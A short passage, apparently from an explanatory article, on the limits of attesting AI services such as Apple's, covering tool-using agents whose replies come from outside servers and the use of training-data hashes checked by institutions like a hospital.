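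The omission is understandable for a service that summarises a user's own messages, because such a service has no shared collection to attest. The omission matters more for agents that use tools, which Apple says its expanded service will support. Apple can publish the program that calls a tool, but the tool's reply may come from a server that Apple doesn't control.

A public hash of the training data would mean little to most users. A phone could check that a model was trained on a dataset with a certain Merkle root, but its owner would have no independent reason to expect that root. The hospital would know which roots to expect for its fine-tuning data and dosing guidelines, because its own staff approved them. It would have to add those checks to its system itself, using methods like those in Laminator and Atlas.
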